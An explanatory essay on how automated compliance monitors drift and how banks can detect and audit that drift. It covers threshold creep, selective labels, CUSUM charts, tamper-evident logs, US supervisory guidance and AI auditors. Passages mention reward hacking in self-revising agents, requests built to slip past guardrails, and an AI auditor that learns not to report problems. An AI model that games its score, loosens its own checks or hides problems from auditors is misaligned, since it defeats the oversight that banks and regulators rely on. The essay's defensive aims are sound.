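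Political scientists' use of the term "policy drift" comes from Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), which studies how American social programs came to protect people less while remaining in law. Hacker defined drift as a change in a policy's effect without a significant change in its structure. Galvin and Hacker's *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (2020) gives the example of a minimum wage that lawmakers don't raise with inflation.

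Drift in this sense requires the formal rule to stay the same, whereas a monitor can drift by changing its settings every night. Policy drift is also often deliberate. Hacker argued that opponents of a popular program may prefer to block updates to it because an open attack would probably fail. TD Bank's managers did something similar when they turned down proposals for new filters, but that isn't policy drift, because they made a decision.

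### How a monitor that never changes can drift

The US Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). An inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, so a monitor that still uses $10,000 now flags sums worth about a seventh as much as in 1972. The number of cash reports has risen by about 62% since fiscal year 2002, and GAO says inflation may have contributed. This case fits Hacker's sense of drift better than it fits policy drift, because the monitor still enforces the written rule exactly and the Treasury knows that inflation has lowered the threshold's real value.

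Policy can drift even when a firm's settings stay the same, because those settings can become outdated without anyone noticing. Citigroup staff loosened a limit on share-price movements for the volatile markets of March 2020. Once markets calmed, the unchanged limit was much looser than anyone intended. Similarly, a jailbreak detector becomes outdated if nobody retrains it as attackers change their wording.

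Forbidding a monitor to update itself therefore doesn't prevent drift, but it makes the cause easier to find, because either the conduct it monitors or people's intentions must have changed.

### How the intended rule can move

People's intentions can change as they judge cases. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this happening to nine professional developers testing a tool for writing automatic checks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, had picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. The developers graded some of its answers as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their grades.

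Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable answer to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues called the shift "criteria drift" and concluded that people can't fully settle their criteria before they start grading.

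Nine people working for up to 40 minutes is weak evidence, and no law or written policy held them to a fixed standard. But bank analysts also have a lot of room for interpretation, since the FFIEC calls the decision to report suspicious activity inherently subjective. If their idea of "suspicious" changes over a year, a monitor retrained on their verdicts will change with it. Its training data will combine verdicts from January and December as if the analysts had applied the same rule throughout.

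### Learning only from what the monitor flags

Suppose a bank groups its customers by line of business, and its monitor stops flagging any group that produces 50 false alerts in a row. If 2% of every group's alerts are real breaches, the chance that a group's first 50 alerts are all false is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The monitor will therefore stop flagging about 36% of the groups after their first 50 alerts, although they are as risky as the rest.

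The monitor will probably silence the remaining groups soon, because a run of 50 false alerts can begin at any time. By the hundredth alert, it will have silenced 73% of the groups, and the average group lasts about 87 alerts. The bank could require 228 false alerts in a row, which would cut the chance of silencing a group at the first opportunity to 1%. Even then, the monitor would silence the average group after about 5,000 alerts.

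No later data corrects the mistake, because a silenced group produces no alerts for analysts to judge. Analysts see fewer alerts, but 2% of them are still real. If a review costs $5 and a missed breach costs $1,000, as in the earlier payment example, reviewing an alert prevents $20 of harm on average. After subtracting the $5 review, the bank loses an average of $15 for every alert the monitor no longer raises.

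Counting confirmations, as LiSA does, wouldn't help much, because fifty confirmations with no contradictions give a lower bound of 0.94, far above LiSA's threshold of 0.55. The group's alerts are in fact nearly always false, but that isn't a good enough reason to stop checking them.

Researchers call this kind of gap the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing a new system often come from the same decision process the system is supposed to improve. If a bank tests a new monitor on old verdicts, the test includes no data from the groups the old monitor ignored.

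*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated company data, includes an example. One task asks an agent to find order thieves among 308 couriers whom a fraud-detection engine had warned but never deactivated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra studied couriers warned earlier in the year and labeled them thieves if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. Its predictions scored 0.932 against those labels, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the engine's history was reliable in only one direction, so a model could match it closely and still repeat its mistakes. Astra wasn't simply careless, since its note called the labels proxies and the longer version of the task had recommended them.

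A monitor that blocks events has the opposite gap. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) discusses fraud detection, where a payment that goes through eventually proves honest or fraudulent, but nobody learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. According to the paper, training on these incomplete labels can increase unfairness between groups of customers. A monitor that only flags events will therefore tend to become too lenient without anyone noticing, while one that blocks them will tend to become too strict.

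Money-laundering monitors can err in both directions because the verdicts they receive are unreliable. *AMLgentex* (2025) points out that investigators may report a harmless transaction out of caution, or wrongly close a real case. They may also treat an account as suspicious only because it has dealt with a risky one. The authorities rarely confirm or correct these judgments, and by the time they do, launderers may have changed their methods.

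### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Police departments have used software to decide where to send patrols based on past crime records, and patrols then add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this feedback mathematically. Its simplest model has one officer and two areas. Each day, the officer visits an area chosen at random, with probability proportional to its number of recorded crimes. Any crime the officer finds there is added to the record, which makes another visit more likely.

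If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. If each area starts with one recorded crime, every division is equally likely. But if a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols in the model, although dividing them in proportion to crime would give it only about 52%. Its slightly higher rate produces slightly more records, which lead to more visits and still more records.

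Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. In a simulation of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, their model sent every patrol to the busier one, which should have received about 57% of them.

Residents' crime reports help a lot because they don't depend on where the officer goes. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, suppose residents' reports are accurate and count as much as the officer's discoveries. The paper's formula then gives the second area about 54% of patrols, close to the correct 52%. A bank gets much less help from such reports, because few people outside a laundering scheme can report it.

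The researchers also found a correction. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the department should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. The remaining data reflect the true rates. This works only while both areas get some visits, so it couldn't correct the data for a customer group if the monitor has suppressed all alerts about it.

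### Small steps that add up

Suppose a bank lets its monitor change a threshold every week but rejects any change of more than 5%. A monitor that raises the threshold by 2% a week will pass this test every time, yet after a year the threshold will be about 2.8 times its original level (1.02⁵²). If a filter meant only to check deposits small enough to avoid a cash report starts with a lower limit of $7,000, that limit will exceed the $10,000 reporting level after 19 weeks. The filter will then ignore every deposit it was meant to check.

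Such small steps matter mainly when they go in the same direction. If the threshold were equally likely to rise or fall by 2% each week, it would typically end the year within about 15% of its starting point. Missing feedback can move it steadily in one direction, because analysts regularly report false alerts to the monitor but rarely report breaches it missed.

The release test for Sangfor's guardrail has this weakness too, because Ming and colleagues apply the 5-point limit on losses only to the change from the previous version. The guardrail scored 96.65 on requests in classical Chinese after its first round of training. It could then have lost 5 points in each of the next five rounds and still passed the part of the test that checks performance on earlier threats. Its score would have fallen to 71.65, slightly below the 72.68 it scored before SESG trained it on classical Chinese.

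The classical Chinese score fell only 0.4 points over those five rounds and never dropped below 95. This is likely because SESG starts each round from the same base model and trains it on examples from every earlier round, so one version's losses don't pass to the next. An extra training stage in the fifth round, which SESG ran because of a weak result on role-play, also raised the classical Chinese score from 93.76 to 96.41.

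SESG's release test doesn't include the six general safety benchmarks that Ming and colleagues track, so a falling score on any of them wouldn't block a release. On one of these, OpenAI's content-moderation test, the guardrail's score fell from 77.75 to 73.76 in the fourth round, then recovered to 76.95 in the fifth.

According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023), Nasdaq promised to alert traders to expected changes of 10% or more, but these changes are also measured against the previous version. If weekly retraining cut fill rates by 9% each time, they would fall by roughly half in seven weeks without triggering an alert. Nasdaq would be unlikely to release such versions, because each one has to improve on the last. Still, a series of small gains in fill rates could come with small losses in protection.

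The fixed range of waits limits how far this can go, since at worst every normal wait ends up at one extreme. Nasdaq also publishes monthly fill rates and mark-outs, so anyone who compared this year's figures with last year's would see any slow decline.

The instability threshold that triggers the 12-millisecond wait has no such range. Nasdaq recalculates it from the previous day's trading, so if prices became a little more volatile every month, the threshold would keep rising, and a price movement that once triggered the longer wait would no longer do so. That is drift if the rule should protect investors from large movements, but not if it should protect them only from unusual ones.

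The largest changes in the waiting time were the two cuts from the original half-second. Nasdaq proposed them openly and the SEC approved them, so they weren't drift.

### A better score and a worse monitor

A score can be a good guide to a rule's purpose at first and a bad one later. Suppose a bank judges its monitor by precision, and the monitor raises 1,000 alerts a month. Of these, 600 are obvious mistakes and include no breaches, 300 are ambiguous and include 30 breaches, and 100 are blatant and include 50 breaches. The monitor improves its precision in two stages.

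| What the monitor flags | Alerts | Real breaches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything it flagged originally | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Ambiguous and blatant cases | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Blatant cases only | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The first stage is excellent tuning because it removes 600 useless alerts without missing any more breaches. The second misses 30 of the 80 breaches, yet raises the score even more. A manager who saw the first improvement would have good reason to trust the score and might not look closely at the second. The monitor now finds only laundering that is easy to prove, although nobody changed the goal or the rule.

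Galvin and Hacker use "conversion" for cases where people adapt an existing policy to new purposes, often by reinterpreting ambiguous rules. Something similar happens to this bank's monitor, but without anyone reinterpreting the rules.

The number of reports a bank files can also become a misleading score. If analysts report doubtful cases to protect the bank from penalties, a monitor that learns from their decisions will learn to find whatever worries the bank's lawyers. In a June 2026 letter to FinCEN, members of Congress made the related complaint that current enforcement drives resources into "liability mitigation" instead of finding laundering risks, according to Orrick's summary. They were arguing for lighter requirements, so the letter isn't neutral evidence, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

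AI agents that review their own failures and revise their strategies may have the same problem. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists reward hacking among the dangers for such agents, along with errors that reinforce themselves through memory. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score stands for. The survey classifies these risks but doesn't measure how often a self-revising monitor would encounter them.

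### When drift is an improvement

Some drift brings a monitor closer to a rule's purpose, but that doesn't make the change authorized. If a bank's monitor gradually stopped reporting cash transactions under $72,880, it would restore roughly the reach the rule had in 1972, and staff would have more time for suspicious cases. The lawmakers who wrote to FinCEN also want higher thresholds. But the bank would be breaking the law, because only the government can change the reporting threshold.

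The compliance officer or senior management normally has authority over a bank's own rules. If they see what has changed, understand what the bank would lose and accept it, the bank has a new rule and the drift is over. Silence shouldn't count as acceptance. However, a manager who notices that alerts are falling, welcomes the savings and asks no questions has made a choice, much like the politicians in Hacker's account who let a program fall out of date, and should answer for it.

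The people who judge individual cases should also be heard. The developers in Shankar and colleagues' study found problems they hadn't anticipated, and a firm that held its monitor to the first draft of a rule would lose this kind of knowledge. But people can read the same rule differently. All the developers had a criterion against hashtags. One took it to mean that the model shouldn't extract the company name from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which was right for only one. Analysts can propose a better reading of a rule, but someone has to choose one reading for the whole bank.

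People harmed by drift may object to it. Galvin and Hacker studied four areas of American policy and found that drift led disadvantaged groups to organize and seek changes. Major legislation followed in health care and welfare, but not in labor law or disability insurance. People are less likely to object when a monitor is responsible for the drift. A bank keeps its thresholds secret, so honest customers can't tell that its monitor has become stricter with them than with others. Victims of a crime that money laundering made profitable are even less likely to trace the crime to the monitor.

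The people judging the drift may have changed their standards along with the monitor. Analysts who haven't seen an alert about a restaurant for a year may come to believe that restaurants were never a concern, and they will say so if the compliance officer asks. To judge the change fairly, the officer needs a record of the rule's purpose and of how people decided actual cases before the monitor began to change.

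## How drift can be detected and audited

To find out whether a monitor has drifted, a compliance officer has to compare it with something that hasn't drifted along with it. This could be a set of old cases, new verdicts from people, or an earlier version of the monitor. Each comparison misses some kinds of drift, so a firm usually needs more than one.

### Running every version on the same cases

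The test by effect, which separates tuning from rule changes, can also reveal drift. It needs a reference set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. A bank's set might hold 200 past cases of structuring and 800 innocent deposits, each with a verdict and the reason for it. After every change to the monitor, the bank runs the new version on all 1,000 cases and compares the outcomes with those of both the original and the previous version.

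Comparing each new threshold with the original catches slow drift. A monitor that raises its threshold by 2% a week never breaks a 5% limit on single changes. But the threshold is 2% above the original after one week, 4.04% after two and 6.12% after three, so the third change would break a 5% limit on total drift. A threshold that started at $7,000 would then be at $7,428, and the bank could stop the increases long before it passed $10,000.

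A reference set reveals drift only in the kinds of case it contains. If restaurants account for 1% of structuring cases, a random sample of 200 will include about two restaurants and has a 13% chance of including none. A monitor that stopped flagging restaurants would therefore score almost the same on the set. The bank can deliberately add more restaurant cases, but only if someone thinks to include them.

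To detect policy drift, a test's correct answers have to come from people who judged the cases by the purpose of the rule. When Pal and colleagues built a public test for guardrails like Uber's, they based every answer on the same list of permitted requests that the guardrail enforces. That is a good way to check whether a guardrail follows its list. But if the list wrongly permits something, the answer key does too, and a guardrail that permits it is marked correct.

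Reference sets also become outdated. If TD Bank had assembled one in 2016, it would have contained no Zelle payments, and a monitor could have scored perfectly on it while missing every suspicious Zelle payment. Changes in the law can also make a set outdated. If Congress raised the cash-report threshold to $30,000, some of the old answers would be wrong. The bank should therefore add new cases regularly and correct the answers when the rule changes, but report results on the original cases separately so that it keeps a fixed point of comparison. One sign of an outdated set is that a monitor catches 95% of the breaches in it but only 70% of those that reviewers find in recent events.

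The monitor must not be able to edit the test set. If it misses 12 of the 200 structuring cases, deleting those 12 raises its detection rate from 94% to 100%. The set can also change indirectly. Suppose the bank's software automatically replaces the set's old answers with analysts' latest verdicts on similar cases. If analysts stop suspecting restaurants, the answers will change along with the monitor, and the test will not detect the drift.

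### Sampling the events the monitor didn't flag

In a random audit, people review randomly chosen events, including ones the monitor didn't flag. Banks call reviews of unflagged activity below-the-line testing, and U.S. Bank abandoned tests of this kind in 2012. Because the events are drawn from current conduct, reviewers can find a kind of breach that nobody thought to put in the reference set.

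The drawback is that rare breaches take a great many reviews to find. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 random unflagged events and find no breaches. If a share p of all unflagged events are breaches, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 0.001, so the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged events are breaches. (A handy approximation for the upper bound after n clean reviews is 3/n.)

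An upper bound of 0.1% still allows for 1,000 missed breaches in a million unflagged events. If the monitor caught 200 breaches over the same period, the audit is consistent with its having caught anywhere from one in six breaches to all of them. At ten minutes each, the 3,000 reviews would take one person about three months. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every breach they see. If they recognize only half, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%.

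Detecting a change is even harder. Suppose the share of breaches among unflagged events doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%. A sample of 3,000 would contain an average of 1.5 breaches before the change and 3 afterwards, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the bank would have to review about 37,000 events in each period.

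Banks can save a lot of work by sampling more heavily just under the threshold. Suppose a million unflagged events include 1,000 breaches, half of them among the 20,000 events with scores closest to the threshold. A sample of 1,000 from this band would contain about 25 breaches, while 1,000 from the remaining events would usually contain one or none. Sampling the band is a good way to test whether the threshold is too high, but it is unlikely to reveal that retraining has given every restaurant a very low score, because the restaurants' deposits are then nowhere near the threshold. The bank therefore also needs some samples from the whole range of scores, preferably from each line of business.

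### Cumulative-sum charts

Audit results go up and down by chance, which makes a small, lasting change hard to see. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for factory inspection that adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. It is known as a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. To detect a rise, the firm calculates a running total S each week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

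Here xₜ is this week's count of mistakes, m is the normal count, and S starts at zero. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h.

The firm chooses k and h. The allowance k is the excess that the chart does not count each week, and firms usually set it to half the increase they want to detect. A larger h means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

Suppose reviewers judge 400 events a week, in a fixed mix of flagged and unflagged. They normally disagree with the monitor on 9 of them, with a standard deviation of 3. The bank wants to detect an increase to 12, so it sets k to 1.5 and h to 15, which is five standard deviations. Each week it adds the number of disagreements to S and subtracts 10.5, resetting S to zero if the result is negative.

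| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 8 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| S | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 16 |

The alarm comes in week 11. None of these weeks looks alarming by itself, and a rule that reacted only to counts more than three standard deviations above normal would not have raised an alarm unless a week's count exceeded 18. The chart also shows roughly when the drift began. S was last at zero in week 3, so an auditor would look first at changes made around then.

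The next table gives standard figures for the average number of weeks before an alarm. The figures are for charts with a k of half a standard deviation and a second total to detect decreases.

| Real change in the weekly average | Chart with h at 4 standard deviations | Chart with h at 5 | Alarm only when one week is 3 standard deviations off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the alarm is false | 168 | 465 | 370 |
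| Half a standard deviation | 27 | 38 | 155 |
| One standard deviation | 8.4 | 10.4 | 44 |
| Two standard deviations | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

With h at five standard deviations, the bank gets a false alarm about once in nine years and detects the increase from 9 to 12 in about ten weeks. These figures assume that the weekly counts are independent and follow a normal distribution. The distribution of small mistake counts is somewhat lopsided, so false alarms would be a bit more common in practice.

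One chart for the whole bank could easily miss a change that affects only restaurants. If the bank keeps 50 charts, one for each line of business, it will probably notice such a change sooner, but it should expect a false alarm from one of them about every nine weeks.

The chart also depends on m, the normal count. If the bank keeps recalculating m from recent months, slow drift becomes part of what counts as normal. The chart also misses drift if the reviewers' standards shift along with the monitor's, because the two will still disagree on about 9 events a week. To check for this, the bank can slip old, already decided cases into the reviewers' queue and see whether they still reach the same verdicts.

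### Planted cases and parallel versions

A planted case is an invented breach that a firm sends through its live system. A bank's staff might use test accounts to make a series of payments that looks like laundering, then see whether an alert reaches an analyst and what the analyst does with it. Planted cases can expose failures that a reference set can't, because reference cases go straight into the monitor. TD Bank, for example, never fed 92% of its transactions into its monitor. Planted payments through an unmonitored channel would have exposed this gap by producing no alerts.

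Planted cases cover only the breaches that someone imagined, and a firm can rarely plant many. If a monitor catches all 20 planted cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 14%. A bank that plants cases has to keep them out of the monitor's training data and withdraw them before anyone files a report with the government. The cases should also look ordinary, because if the bank opened all its test accounts on the same day, the monitor could learn to catch only those accounts.

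Firms can use AI to write planted cases, though a model may refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 wouldn't write attack messages for Pal and colleagues, so they filled in templates instead. They also found that they could easily make difficult cases by sending one agent a proper request meant for another. A request to book a hotel is fine for a travel agent but out of bounds for a banking agent, and nothing in it looks like an attack.

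Another method is to run old and new versions of the monitor side by side on live events. Suppose the version that the compliance officer originally approved and the current version give different results for 2,000 events in a million. Reviewers can examine just those 2,000, whereas a random sample of 3,000 of all the events would include only about six of them. This probably takes less work than any other way of finding out what has changed.

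Running both versions also helps to identify why alerts have changed. If alerts about restaurants fall by half in both versions, the restaurants' conduct has probably changed, but if they fall only in the current version, the monitor has changed. The comparison can't reveal a mistake both versions share, such as failing to recognize a new laundering method. The bank also has to keep the old version working, with all the data it needs.

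### What to record about each change

Once a bank has found drift, an auditor needs a record of every change to work out which one caused it and who allowed it. Here is what the record might hold if the bank raised the lower limit of its cash filter from $7,000 to $8,000, as in the earlier example.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Old and new text | The lower limit was $7,000 and is now $8,000 |
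| Evidence | Analysts' verdicts on 100 deposits that the old filter flagged |
| Proposer | The monitor, version 41 |
| Approver | The compliance officer's name, the time, and the material the officer saw |
| Cases whose outcome changed | The filter no longer flags 33 of the deposits: 3 cases of structuring and 30 innocent ones |
| A way back | Version 41, with its settings and instructions for restoring it |

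A retrained model has no useful text to compare, so the bank has to keep both versions of the model, the training data and the training program. The list of changed cases then matters most, because it shows in ordinary terms what the retraining did.

The evidence given to auditors should include proposals that failed. Suppose a monitor tries 20 useless rule changes, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will look like an improvement. An auditor who sees only that proposal will greatly overestimate the evidence for it.

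Restoring the old version also doesn't produce the alerts the bank missed in the meantime. The bank needs to keep the events so that it can run the restored version on them, much as U.S. Bank had to re-examine old transactions.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Someone could hide a bad change by editing the record. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by using hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Changing even one digit of the data almost certainly produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make different data produce the same one.

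Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 40 to show that the limit was always $8,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The forger can update the hash stored in entry 41, but that changes entry 41's own hash, so it no longer matches the one stored in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log.

A person who controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recompute every later hash. The bank therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside its control, such as an external auditor. If it does this daily, nobody can secretly rewrite anything older than a day. The hash doesn't disclose the bank's thresholds, so the bank can share it without helping launderers. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records this way in 1991, and their company, Surety, later printed a hash every week in the classified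 section of *The New York Times*, where nobody could alter it.

A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries, such as a record that the monitor tested a change on 1,000 cases when it used 10. Changes that nobody entered will also be missing from the log. A separate program can check for these missing changes by hashing the settings in use every night and comparing the result with the hash of the last approved settings.

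### Replaying a past decision

Suppose an auditor wants to know why a $9,400 deposit in March produced no alert. Replaying the decision takes four steps:

1. The auditor retrieves the deposit as the monitor received it, along with the customer's history and the figures for similar customers as they stood that day. Later corrections could change the result.
2. The auditor loads the version and settings that were in force, and checks their hashes against the log.
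3. The auditor runs the monitor and compares the result with the recorded one. If they differ, the record is incomplete or wrong, or the monitor doesn't always give the same answer.
4. The auditor runs the same deposit through earlier versions until one flags it. The change after that version let the deposit through.

Nasdaq's promise to keep every version of its model makes this kind of search possible. Banks have to keep much more than the model, because a score can depend on a customer's whole history.

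Language models make replay harder because many can give different answers to the same question. If a guardrail blocks a certain message 70% of the time, one replay has a 30% chance of contradicting an accurate record that it blocked the message, so the auditor should run the message many times. If the recorded answer never appears in 20 attempts, its true frequency is probably below 14%, and the auditor has good reason to suspect that the setup or the record is wrong.

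### When a supplier changes the model

Many firms rent the language model behind their monitor from a supplier, who may update it without the firm changing anything. The firm's change log will then be empty even though its monitor behaves differently.

Pal and colleagues tried five models in the same guardrail, and the share of the most common legitimate requests that it approved ranged from 49% to 100%. The model that Uber chose approved the highest share of legitimate requests, but it also let through 15% of a set of general attacks, more than any of the others. Uber runs this model on its own machines because outside services were too slow. This also means that the model stays the same until Uber replaces it.

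A firm that depends on a supplier can ask for a fixed, dated version and for notice before the supplier retires it. The firm should also run its reference set every day, even when it has changed nothing, and treat any unexplained difference in the results as a new version that needs approval. Because a language model's results can vary from run to run, the firm should first repeat the test on an unchanged system to learn how much variation is normal.

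A reference set for detecting drift needs both breaches and permitted events. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was much good at the task. If a monitor's default answer similarly flipped from "breach" to "permitted", its accuracy would appear to collapse when tested only on breaches and to improve greatly when tested only on permitted events. Testing it on both would show that the default had flipped.

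### What US bank supervisors expect

The main US guidance on checking banks' models is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued together on 17 April 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering work. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

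Under SR 26-2, validation means evaluating whether a model performs as expected and what its limitations are. Banks generally validate a model before its first use. If they urgently need to use it before then, they should tell its users about its limitations and consider extra controls. How often they validate it afterwards depends partly on how often and how much it changes. Banks also monitor whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. They should compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and consider adjusting or rebuilding it if results stay outside their set limits.

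This advice is sensible for finding drift, but it leaves the hardest parts to the bank. It omits comparing each version with the original as well as with the previous one. Comparing outputs with outcomes is also much easier for a model that predicts loan defaults than for one that looks for money laundering, because the bank eventually learns who repaid.

The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

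The guidance also excludes generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks), because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It excludes simple rule-based software too, so a filter that flags cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 is probably not covered, while a statistical model that scores the same deposits is. If an AI agent retrains that model every night, the guidance applies to the model but not to the agent. The agencies say, however, that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance leaves out.

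In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies said they planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC took a more substantial step on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The US government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in an executive order that autumn, so the framework covers ordinary AI tools as well as very advanced ones. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

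The framework bases the strength of controls on how much harm a system could do, not how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a crude program that can change a bank's thresholds could need more oversight than a language model that only drafts proposals.

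Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a framework under which banks may reassess a system after a material change, and adjust how often they check it if it relies on a supplier's continuously updated model. Their monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. These steps are optional because the framework, like the guidance, sets no enforceable standards. A bank could let its monitor drift for a year without breaching either, though it could still be breaking the Bank Secrecy Act.

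*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. Federal agencies have also proposed guidance on the risks of relying on outside suppliers and have extended the public comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

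### Who should audit

The staff who run a monitor should do the daily checks, because they can react fastest. Other people should check it too, since the staff may have proposed the rule changes or benefited from the lighter workload.

SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. U.S. Bank had people with the expertise to run threshold tests and report the results, but they couldn't make the bank act on them. The Federal Reserve also describes a separate job for internal auditors, who check whether validation is done rigorously but generally don't repeat it themselves.

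The guidance adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how the bank organizes its departments. This is partly true, since a reviewer in another department who signs without reading is no use. But it's hard to rigorously review a system that is also your main job, which was the OCC's complaint about a validator at U.S. Bank in 2010.

An outside auditor is further from the bank's budget disputes, but the bank still chooses and pays the auditor. Government examiners don't have that conflict, but they may visit only every year or so, and a monitor that changes nightly could go through hundreds of versions between visits. Using all of them makes sense, provided that at least one auditor draws the random sample personally, keeps part of the reference set hidden from the monitor's staff, and reports to the board.

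### When the auditor is also an AI

At ten minutes each, the 37,000 reviews needed to detect a doubling in missed breaches would occupy about twelve people for three months. An AI auditor could do them in much less time, but its results are useful only if it catches breaches that the monitor misses.

Suppose the monitor misses 10% of breaches, and the auditor would also miss 10% if it worked alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of breaches get past both. If the auditor misses half of the breaches that the monitor missed, 5% do. If the two run on the same model and miss the same kinds of breaches, nearly 10% could get past both, and the bank would still have a clean audit report. The auditor's overall accuracy doesn't show this overlap, but a bank can estimate it by giving the auditor known breaches that the monitor missed and counting how many it finds.

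Auditing with a model from a different developer should help. Pal and colleagues had a different family of models write many of their test cases so that the guardrail wouldn't be judging its own text. But different models can still share a mistake if they work from the same faulty list or the same wrong verdicts. The auditor should therefore get the original events and the rule's purpose, and reach its own verdict before it sees the monitor's.

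Like a human approver, the auditor needs its own measure of success and cases that the monitor didn't choose. If the bank judges the auditor by how often it agrees with the monitor, the auditor will learn not to report problems. The people being monitored are also a threat, because a message that gets past a guardrail might also get past an AI auditor that reads the same text. The bank should therefore test the auditor with messages written to deceive it.

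An AI auditor can also drift, especially if it retrains or its supplier updates it. It needs its own reference set and change log, and people have to check some of its work. If they recheck 300 randomly chosen cases that the auditor cleared and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that it is wrong about fewer than 1% of the cases it clears. The recheck would take a person about 50 hours, which is manageable. Finding no mistakes could be enough to justify relying on the auditor for the other 36,700 reviews, if a 1% error rate is acceptable. That rate is too high when the monitor misses only one event in a thousand, because the auditor's mistakes could outnumber the breaches it is looking for.

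Finally, an AI auditor has only the authority the bank gives it. It can report that the monitor has stopped flagging restaurants, but a manager can ignore a report from software more easily than one from a colleague. To address this, the bank can name a person who must answer each serious finding in writing by a deadline, and have the auditor send the same findings to the board. It could also let the auditor restore the last approved version of the monitor when the reference set shows a large loss, because people have already accepted that version. The auditor shouldn't be able to write a replacement, since it would then be auditing its own work.
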